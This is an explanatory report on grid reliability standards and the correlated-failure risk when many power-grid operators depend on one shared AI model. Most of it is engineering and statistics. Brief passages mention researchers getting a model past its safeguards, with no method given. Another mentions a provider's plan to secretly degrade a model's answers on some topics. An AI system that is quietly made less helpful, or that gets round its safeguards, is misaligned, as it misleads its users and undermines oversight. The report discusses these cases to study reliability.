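# Grid Reliability Standards and AI Models Shared by Many Operators

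## How the grid is kept reliable and where operators use AI

Grid reliability standards set how large a failure an electricity system must be able to withstand. They require operators, the organisations that balance or run part of a power grid, to keep margins of spare generating capacity and spare room on power lines. Engineers and regulators sized those margins on the expectation that large failures rarely coincide.

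Operators now also use artificial intelligence, and some buy it from the same suppliers. If many relied on one AI model, or on several models that make similar errors, they could all make mistakes at the same time, and margins sized for unrelated failures might be too small. The seriousness of this risk depends a good deal on what the AI does in control rooms and planning offices, where so far it mostly produces forecasts and advice.

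### Balancing, contingencies and reserves

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers use, second by second. Batteries help, but supply and demand must still balance, because a battery acts as a generator when it discharges and as a customer when it charges. The frequency of the alternating current reflects this balance. It is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, gives 59.8 to 60.2 hertz as the typical range and describes a fall of 0.2 hertz as a major event. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers. Generators may then disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage.

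In much of the United States, independent organisations that own no power plants balance the grid. PJM covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) most of California, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) a band of central states, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) most of Texas. Elsewhere in the country, utilities balance their own areas, and in Europe national transmission companies do so. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a grid with about 1,250 generating units, more than 142 gigawatts of capacity and over 27 million customers. Control-room staff manage the grid over the next minutes and hours. Planners work out whether it will stay reliable next week with a line out for repair, or in some years' time with a new power plant or data centre attached.

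Both groups spend much of their effort on contingencies, which are unexpected losses of grid elements such as generators, lines or transformers. Under the basic rule, called N-1, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single element. If a 1,000-megawatt nuclear unit trips, automatic controls on other generators slow the fall in frequency within seconds. Over the next few minutes, the operator calls on its contingency reserve, the capacity it holds to replace a sudden loss. Many operators pool their reserves with neighbours so that each can hold less.

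Organizations that do not run grids themselves write the reliability rules. In North America, a nonprofit called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and violations can bring fines. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, drafts common rules that the European Commission can adopt as binding law. ERCOT lists NERC's security standards among its obstacles to using machine learning, because their definitions may need revision before operators can place critical grid systems in the cloud, where other industries do their heavy computation. Stewart and colleagues note that many smaller utilities face lighter regulation and have moved to cloud services quickly.

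### Foundation models and the tools built on them

Most AI in grid work is fairly old-fashioned machine learning. Engineers train a model on records of past demand, weather or equipment failures to predict one thing. A foundation model, by contrast, is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. The best-known ones are large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to ERCOT, foundation models are attractive because they can be asked about many tasks from the start, whereas a traditional model needs data from its own field and laborious setup.

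Most utilities could not afford to train such a model, so they build on someone else's. Some engineers use transfer learning, keeping most of a pre-trained model and repurposing its final layers for a related problem. Others send their questions to the model over the internet. In either case, the foundation model on which a vendor or an operator has built its own tool is the upstream model. It is a shared model when several operators depend on it, knowingly or not.

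The clearest example in the utility business is in customer service, far from the control room. Octopus Energy, a British electricity retailer, runs a customer-service chatbot on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Stewart and colleagues report that it handles 44% of the company's customer inquiries, the work of about 250 people. GPT is the upstream model and the chatbot is the tool. If a second retailer bought a GPT-based chatbot from another vendor, the two companies would share a model without having any dealings with each other.

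It is harder to tell which models underlie the tools used closer to grid operations. CAISO has been piloting OATI Genie, an assistant from the software vendor OATI that combines generative AI with conventional machine learning and fixed rules. The Idaho report describes what Genie does in some detail but does not name its generative model.

### What AI does in grid work

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. An operator that underestimates tomorrow's demand, or overestimates tomorrow's wind, may start the day with too few generators ready. ERCOT has built its own tools to forecast the charge left in the state's batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads (big customers that can vary how much power they draw). The tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead and a week ahead, and they update every hour. Each forecast averages the predictions of seven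 standard statistical learning models, including random forests (which combine many decision trees) and gradient boosting. A neural network designed for time series provides another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

As ERCOT describes it, none of this involves an upstream model. A neighbouring operator that copied the method would still end up with a different model, because it would train on its own records. The two models could still make the same errors, but the operators would be much less closely linked than if both queried the same language model.

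Utilities use similar methods to forecast the weather and to predict which transformers will overload in a heat wave or which branches will fall on a power line. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that, as of October 2026, the main uses of AI included forecasting demand and deciding which maintenance to do first, and that outputs that were uneven or couldn't be audited were holding back wider deployment.

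Generative AI has come closest to daily operations in outage planning. Power plants and lines need maintenance, and the operator has to decide which of them can be out of service at the same time. At CAISO, staff have traditionally read through large numbers of outage reports, many in free text, often under time pressure. The AI tool Genie picks out the relevant terms, matches each outage against maps, weather and live grid measurements, and answers in ordinary language. A person still makes the decision, but relies on a summary that can leave out an important outage.

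Long queues have drawn a lot of investment to the review of interconnection requests. Before a new plant can connect, the operator must study its effect on the rest of the system, and at SPP those studies have taken 18 to 27 months. SPP has been working with Hitachi and the chipmaker NVIDIA on a tool that would automate the simulations and, SPP says, cut the time by up to 80%. Applicants can still choose a conventional study, which also gives SPP a baseline for comparison. PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review application documents. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a developer has proved its right to the land. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), an article on interconnection planning, reports that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning. A mistake in this work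 would take years to reach the physical grid, and engineers would have many chances to catch it.

AI support for staff in real time is mostly still at the planning stage. Southern California Edison has a generative chatbot called Orca that answers engineers' questions from the company's manuals and data, but it serves the centre that looks after the utility's telecommunications network. ERCOT's August 2025 review lists language models only under potential uses. In one, a model would read live grid measurements and recommend actions in an emergency, including load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The review warns that language models have been trained on little power engineering data, lack safety guardrails and are not designed to guarantee that their output will obey physical laws. Models have improved a great deal since then, so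 the concern about training data may have weakened. The concern about physical laws applies to any model that produces text without a physical check.

### Advice and automatic action

Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2026, after a company summit on applying AI to the regional operator's work, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." He added that the human operator's discretion mattered more than ever. The uses he listed as suitable include outage planning, forecasting, operator training and checking how well generators follow instructions. These are one operator's intentions, though PJM is among the largest in the world. The Idaho report describes the industry similarly, with operators cautious about fully autonomous optimisation because a bad decision can breach physical limits at once.

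There are exceptions on the local distribution network, where a single action has smaller consequences. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to spot transformers close to failure. Stewart and colleagues class the system as closed-loop, meaning it acts on its own output, and cite reports that it has prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. They also describe wildfire detection systems in which a model's alarm can trigger the disconnection of a line. They recommend hybrid designs with a manual fallback for actions with serious consequences. In one such design, a neural network proposes a control action, which is carried out only if a conventional physics calculation confirms it.

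AI that only advises operators can still affect reliability, however. A forecast, for example, helps determine how many generators are running when something goes wrong. ERCOT suggests that machine learning could eventually forecast how much reserve and other backup service the system needs, which ERCOT now calculates once a year. This is a reasonable idea because the yearly figure can fall short under stressed conditions. But the model would then be setting the safety margin, and if its forecast was too low when the grid was under stress, control-room staff would have no particular reason to notice until they needed the capacity.

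Staff also need to be able to inspect an AI system's work to correct it. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what a system had read, what it had done or why.

### How many operators share an upstream model

Nobody appears to have published a census of which foundation models underlie the tools that grid operators use in North America or Europe, so there is no public figure for how many operators share one.

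New York State has begun the nearest thing to a count of the AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days. Robert Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) calls this an audit, but so far it is an inquiry with no findings. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which reprints his article, the utilities must also disclose their AI policies and protocols, which the commission will judge against accepted frameworks for AI governance. The regulators' concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattack and "functional brittleness". The uses they already know of are modest: predicting outages and demand, analysing drone images of vegetation, and a system called GridCARE that helps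 National Grid find capacity for large new customers. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, also lists facility inspections and customer service.

The order defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it covers both a decades-old demand forecast and a new chatbot. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will report twice a year and must state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, which should at least separate the forecast from the chatbot. Neither account mentions a duty to name the supplier or the upstream model. If the order contains no such duty, two utilities could truthfully list different products without disclosing that both use the same model. The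 first inventories were due around 16 November 2026, and the commission had apparently published no results from them by early December.

The remaining evidence about suppliers is indirect. The Idaho report includes an explicitly non-exhaustive table of commercial products for 13 uses of AI in electricity as of July 2025. GE Vernova, which sells grid software under the name GridOS, appears under four of them, and Google's Tapestry appears under two. Utility Dive's collection includes more recent news that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting. This suggests that the same few suppliers recur, but it is weak evidence of shared models, because the table does not show market share and one vendor may put quite different models into different products.

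NVIDIA is also involved in several projects. It is a partner in SPP's interconnection tool, its technology supports Southern California Edison's Orca, and the meter company Itron is adding NVIDIA processors and software to a platform with more than 13 million connected devices. But two operators that run different models on the same chips have much less in common than two that run the same model.

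Large utilities can build their own AI models, test several products and press suppliers for changes. Small ones tend to buy a finished tool and, as Stewart and colleagues point out, often lack the bargaining power to get it changed, so shared models are probably most common among them. For example, Dairyland Power Cooperative developed a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite and now sells it as a service to other rural electric cooperatives. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses while working with colleagues elsewhere. Each cooperative that subscribes gets a tool it would have struggled to build alone, but it is also exposed to the same model errors as the others.

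## Independent, correlated and common-cause failures

Operators with entirely separate tools can still be wrong on the same day. Judging how much danger a shared model adds requires knowing how often their errors would coincide without it. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants and aircraft software, and much of their arithmetic also applies to AI.

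### Definitions

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability of both is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 handbook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, defines independent failures by this equation and classes all others as dependent. Two failures are positively dependent if they coincide more often than the equation predicts, and negatively dependent if they coincide less often. Correlated errors are errors that are positively dependent, whatever the reason they coincide.

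The handbook applies the term "common-cause failure" when two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as the direct result of a shared cause other than the failure of another component. If an ice storm brings down two power lines, that is a common-cause failure. If one line trips and the power it was carrying overloads a second line, engineers call it a cascade and usually model it separately, because they can trace the link through the network. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that there is still no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, for instance, simultaneous failures count only if they bring down the whole system.

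Analysts often divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared feature that lets the root cause reach every component. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared software, staff, procedures and location among the coupling factors. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) applies the same division to software in digital control systems. In grid forecasting, the root cause might be a lack of ice storms in a model's training data, and the coupling factor would be the model that several operators share. Adding ice storms to the data would improve every operator's forecast. Moving some operators to a different model might leave each operator's error rate unchanged but make simultaneous errors less frequent.

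Errors can also be correlated without any common defect. Two forecasting tools built independently may both miss the same unusual cold snap because it was hard to forecast. Each tool would have its own flaw, so no single repair would fix both.

### The beta factor

Suppose three operators each have a demand forecast that is badly wrong in 1% of hours. If the errors are independent, all three forecasts are badly wrong together in one hour in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about once in 114 years.

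The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the most common way to drop the assumption of independence. It divides each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit all the components together, and the remaining 1 − β hits each component alone. If Q is the total failure probability of one component, then all M components fail together with a probability of roughly

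βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^M

With Q at 1%, β at 10% and three components, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million. All three forecasts are then wrong about once in a thousand hours, or every six weeks.

| Number of systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with a beta factor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
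| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second system still helps a good deal, but a third or fifth system adds almost nothing because the shared causes disable it too.

Engineers choose β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen give the IEC 61508 ranges as 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers (the computers that decide whether to shut a plant down) and 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out the decision. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, scores factors such as physical separation, similarity of design and staff training, and gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), guidance from the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends 10% as a presumably conservative value for a first screening. All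 these numbers are rough. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained. The numbers also describe industrial safety equipment, so 10% is only an illustration when applied to AI. For operators that run one model on nearly the same inputs, β could be much higher.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every component or none. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, it can be reasonably accurate for up to three or four components but generally overstates the risk for larger groups. More detailed models allow for partial failures. One of them adds a second number, γ, for the probability that a cause that disables two components also disables a third. If γ is 50% in the example above, shared causes disable all three forecasts once in 2,000 hours instead of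 once in 1,000. Each pair also fails through a shared cause once in 4,000 hours while the third forecast stays sound.

### Why separately built systems still fail together

A beta factor measures shared failures but does not explain why separately built systems would have any. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) found an explanation that requires no shared defect or contact between the builders. At NASA, they were studying a proposal to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, the aircraft would run all the versions, and a majority vote would settle disagreements.

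Imagine all the programs that teams might have written to one specification. For any case x that the software may meet, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that get it wrong. Now pick two programs at random. On that particular case, both are wrong with probability θ(x)², just as independence would suggest. But nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the figure that matters is the average over all cases:

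P(both wrong) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the error rate of a typical program, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. The last step uses the standard formula for variance. Since variance is never negative, separately built programs will on average fail on the same case at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The rates are equal only if every case is equally hard, which almost never happens.

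When one program makes an error, that is evidence that the case was hard, and the other program is more likely to be wrong on a hard case too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under varying conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

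The effect is much larger when errors are rare and concentrated in the same small set of cases. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and no tool ever misses them, while on the other 10% each tool is wrong one time in ten. Each tool's overall error rate is 1%, so if errors were independent, two tools would both be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The actual rate is 10% × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000, which is ten times as often. For three tools, the actual rate is once in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if errors were independent.

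Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they used hypothetical patterns of difficulty that they considered reasonable. In one of them, a typical program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. Using five versions with a majority vote cut the failure rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicted an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. Reaching a failure rate of one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. They also showed that on any input that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

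*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives a small example in which a second program hardly helps. A single program fails on 0.58% of cases, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent. There was already experimental evidence against independence. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and firmly rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

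These results are averages over many possible programs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues add that θ is nearly impossible to estimate for a new project, because that would take many separately written programs. It may be easier to study for AI, since dozens of models can already attempt the same questions. The formula also applies only to systems facing the same case. Grid operators in distant regions have different weather and customers, so their hard days may not coincide. Neighbouring operators in the same heat wave come much closer to facing the same case.

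### Using deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams work separately but nothing steers them towards different approaches, so the same cases tend to be hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when someone makes the teams use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

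The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two systems then both fail on the same case less often than independent systems would.

The example of easy and hard cases shows roughly how demanding this is. Suppose again that each tool is wrong on one in ten of its hard cases, which make up 10% of all cases. The tools are never wrong together if their hard cases do not overlap, and are wrong together once in 1,000 cases if their hard cases are identical. Joint errors fall to the independent rate of once in 10,000 only if no more than a tenth of each tool's hard cases are also hard for the other. If half of them overlap, joint errors are still five times as frequent as independence predicts.

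It is doubtful that anyone can achieve negative covariance on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues write that its practical usefulness "remains moot", and they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. The one negative value they mention came from an experiment, which they call rather contrived, in which researchers had planted the errors. Smaller benefits are easier to defend. If two methods are equally reliable and the combined system fails only when both versions are wrong, one version from each method should do better on average than two versions from the same method. Littlewood and Miller also proved that with five versions and three equally good methods, splitting the versions two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

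The advantage disappears if the alternative method is bad enough. In the running example, two tools built by method A are wrong together once in 1,000 cases. Replacing one of them with a tool that is wrong on a fifth of A's hard cases doubles the joint errors, however different the new tool is elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues report that under majority voting, where two of three versions must be right, one can construct examples in which using three different methods does worse than using one.

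### The effective number of models

Operators often average several forecasts, and for averages there is a simple way to express what correlation costs. Suppose that M models have errors with the same variance v, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use this equal-correlation model for groups of AI agents. The variance of the average error contains M terms of size v, one for each model, and M(M − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by M² gives

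variance of the average = v × [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

With independent errors the variance would be v divided by the number of models. The effective number is therefore the number of independent models that would give the same variance as the correlated set:

effective number = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Five models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent models. As the number of models grows, the effective number rises toward 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones.

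| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Suppose each forecast has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1,000 megawatts. Averaging five forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error to about 450 megawatts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging five reduces it only to about 775, and adding more forecasts cannot reduce it below about 707. ERCOT averages seven models. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess for illustration, averaging them would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.75 independent models.

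Climate scientists faced the same problem earlier, because many climate models are similar. Pennell and Reichler (2010) warn that treating similar models as independent makes the uncertainty in a projection look smaller than it is. A planner who took agreement between five related forecasts as strong confirmation would make the same mistake. The formula also works for yes-or-no failures. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to find that sets of four different medical-imaging models were equivalent, on average, to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent models, depending on the task.

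### What pairwise correlations miss

An effective number describes how much an average varies. It does not give the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every model in a set is wrong. With three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations alone are not enough to determine that rate.

In the example of tools with easy and hard cases, each tool is wrong 1% of the time, each pair is wrong together once in 1,000 cases, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.09. Liu and colleagues describe a different mechanism that can produce the same correlation. With probability ρ, all the systems are right or wrong together, and the rest of the time they are independent. If ρ is about 0.09 and the error rate is 1%, every pair of systems has the same statistics as before, but groups of three or more have different ones.

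| Cases on which | Hard cases, separate errors | Systems that sometimes act as one |
|---|---|---|
| one given system is wrong | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| two given systems are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| all of three are wrong | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| all of five are wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |

Five systems have an effective number of 3.67 under either mechanism, but their co-failure rate differs by a factor of about 900 between the two. Pairwise measurements alone therefore cannot distinguish the mechanisms. Eckhardt and Lee questioned in 1985 whether a single correlation could capture joint errors.

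Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general result, a standard fact of probability theory, and tests how much it matters for current AI. Chen gave the same 330 maths problems to 67 language models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). Chen then predicted this rate from the pairwise correlations alone. The method assumes that each model has a hidden score on every problem and errs when the score falls below a threshold, and it estimates how closely the models' hidden scores move together. It predicted 2.1% using one average correlation and 2.3% using a separate correlation for every pair. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was absent for two models and grew steadily with the size of the group, as one would expect if all the models fail on the same few problems.

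The true rate was about two and a half times the prediction. Because this rests on only 17 problems, Chen puts the ratio anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, since a wrong answer key would look the same as a problem that every model fails. The choice of correlation matters even more than these uncertainties. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers in the formula, instead of the correlation between hidden scores. That gave a prediction of 0.16% and made the true rate look 32 times the prediction.

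The safest way to estimate a co-failure rate is therefore to count the cases in which all the models fail, but this takes a lot of data. If a set of models never fails together in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that joint errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases, an operator would need about 3,000 independent cases without one. Hourly forecasts produce 3,000 cases in about four months, but neighbouring hours are similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Few of those hours fall during storms and heat waves, when a joint error would do the most harm.

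## How one shared model can fail many operators at once

Counting the errors that operators share does not show what caused them, and the remedy depends on the cause. If several operators make the same mistake because their tools share an upstream model, moving some of them to another supplier may help. If the tools have different models but all use the same bad weather forecast, switching suppliers will make no difference.

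A shared dependency can affect many operators at once in at least six ways. The table shows which kinds of failure would still affect all the operators if about half of them switched to another company's model.

| What goes wrong | Would a second supplier spare some operators? |
|---|---|
| The model becomes unavailable | Yes, unless both models run on the same cloud or fall under the same government order |
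| An update changes the model's behaviour | Usually |
| The model gives the same wrong answer to similar inputs | Only if the other model makes different errors |
| Different models read the same faulty data | No |
| Correct answers lead everyone to act alike | No |
| Attackers exploit one weakness at many sites | Sometimes, because models from different companies can share weaknesses |

### When the model becomes unavailable

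If five control rooms use assistants built on one model to summarise outage reports, and the model stops responding at 10 p.m. on a Friday, the staff on shift in all five go back to reading the reports themselves that night.

A withdrawal of this kind happened in June 2026, though it apparently didn't affect any control rooms. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released generally. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it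 cut off all users. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the model reached hundreds of millions of people.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got a normal reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message included advice to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, instead. A tool that followed this advice would have kept working, but if many operators' tools had followed it, they would all have switched from one shared model to another at the same time.

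The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement without a notice period.

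Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to a company statement reported by the German broadcaster DW. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that this covered more than 100 institutions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Anthropic still had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so customers on those platforms may have waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

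The damage seems to have been limited, largely because the models were new. Few organisations could have built an essential tool on a model in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. But the effects spread beyond Anthropic's direct customers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant run by another company, suspended Fable 5 the same day, according to the website OutlierKit. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments also lost access. The case is better evidence of how quickly a model can disappear than of what would happen if operators had relied on it for two years.

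A similar withdrawal would probably affect utilities' cybersecurity first. S&P Global reports that an executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to help critical infrastructure, including local utilities, get AI-enabled cybersecurity tools. If those tools run on only a few models, the withdrawal of one could weaken the defences of many small utilities at once.

A second supplier would have helped in June, since OpenAI's models remained available. But two suppliers can depend on the same cloud. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted the company's cloud region in Northern Virginia for about 15 hours. The messaging app Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and the AI search service Perplexity were among the many services that failed. The outage would also have disrupted operators using different models if those models had all run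 in that region.

Government action can also affect more than one supplier. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and in early July the government cleared a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing, although the June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Delaying a new model is much less serious than losing one already in use. But the administration had still not published its framework in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, which an operator would want to know when choosing a backup model.

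### Updates, wrong answers and faulty data

An update to a shared model can be harder to notice than an outage because the tools keep running while their behavior changes. Suppose an outage-planning assistant has always read "available at reduced output" correctly, but starts counting such plants at full output after an update to its upstream model. Every operator whose tool uses that model would begin overstating its capacity on the same day, even though none of them had changed anything.

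Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned after the withdrawal. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Engineers at every utility using the model might find that a request that worked in early June, such as one to check a forecasting tool's code, no longer does.

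In that case the model notifies users and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8, but notice is not guaranteed. On 11 June, Willison (2026) drew attention to a *Wired* report about another of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had planned to make the model less effective, without telling users, on requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. The policy shows that a provider can degrade some answers in ways customers would struggle to detect, although it did not concern power grids. Operators can reduce the risk by requiring vendors to keep to a fixed version of the model and to rerun old cases before adopting a new one, but a fixed version helps only until the provider retires it.

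A shared model can also cause many operators to make the same error without the model changing. Suppose three neighbouring operators use one model to forecast solar output, and its training data contains few days of heavy wildfire smoke. When smoke covers the region, all three expect too much solar power on the same afternoon. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper considers a single organisation that controls how all its agents are set up. Grid operators are separate organisations, so there may be none that can notice the pattern. Whether a different supplier's model would have forecast the smoky afternoon better depends on how often models from different companies make the same errors.

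Even unrelated models can fail together if they use the same wrong data. Five operators might use five different demand models that all take temperatures from one weather service. If the service predicts a January night five degrees too warm, all five models will underestimate heating demand.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a way to measure this exposure. In the paper's setup, reviewers, which may be AI agents, conventional programs or people, vote on an action, and it goes ahead if enough of them approve. The measure is the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to carry the vote. If three of five reviewers must approve and one stale data feed reaches three of them, that number is one. Adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise it, because the original three are still enough.

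Limiting how far each fault can spread does help. If *m* reviewers must approve and no single fault reaches more than *r* of them, at least *m*/*r* faults, rounded up, are needed. In the example, if no feed could serve more than two of the five reviewers, at least two separate faults would have to occur.

By this measure, three different models that read one corrupted data stream are no better than one. A single model with separate data sources can do better, though this comparison leaves out faults in the model itself. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations. They count the faults that could reach a decision but do not estimate how often those faults occur, and a fault that reaches a reviewer may not mislead it. The five operators with the bad temperature forecast could most obviously protect themselves by using a second weather service or checking the forecast against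 their own thermometers.

### Correct answers and shared weaknesses

Operators can run short of power even when each of them receives a correct answer. Suppose a neighbouring region will have 600 megawatts to spare tomorrow evening. Three operators use forecasting tools to find power they can buy, and each tool correctly identifies the 600 megawatts. Each operator plans to import 500 megawatts and leaves one of its own plants off. Together they are counting on 1,500 megawatts, which is 900 more than the region can spare.

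Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which agents each pursue a sensible goal but together produce a poor result. Using different models would not prevent it, and more accurate models could make it more common because they would agree more often. Operators need to share their plans or reserve the power before counting on it. Grid operators already schedule exchanges of power between their areas, which should catch a conflict this simple. It would be harder to catch among thousands of batteries and flexible customers responding to the same price forecast. A physical version of the problem occurs when data centres disconnect together during a disturbance, each correctly following its own protection settings.

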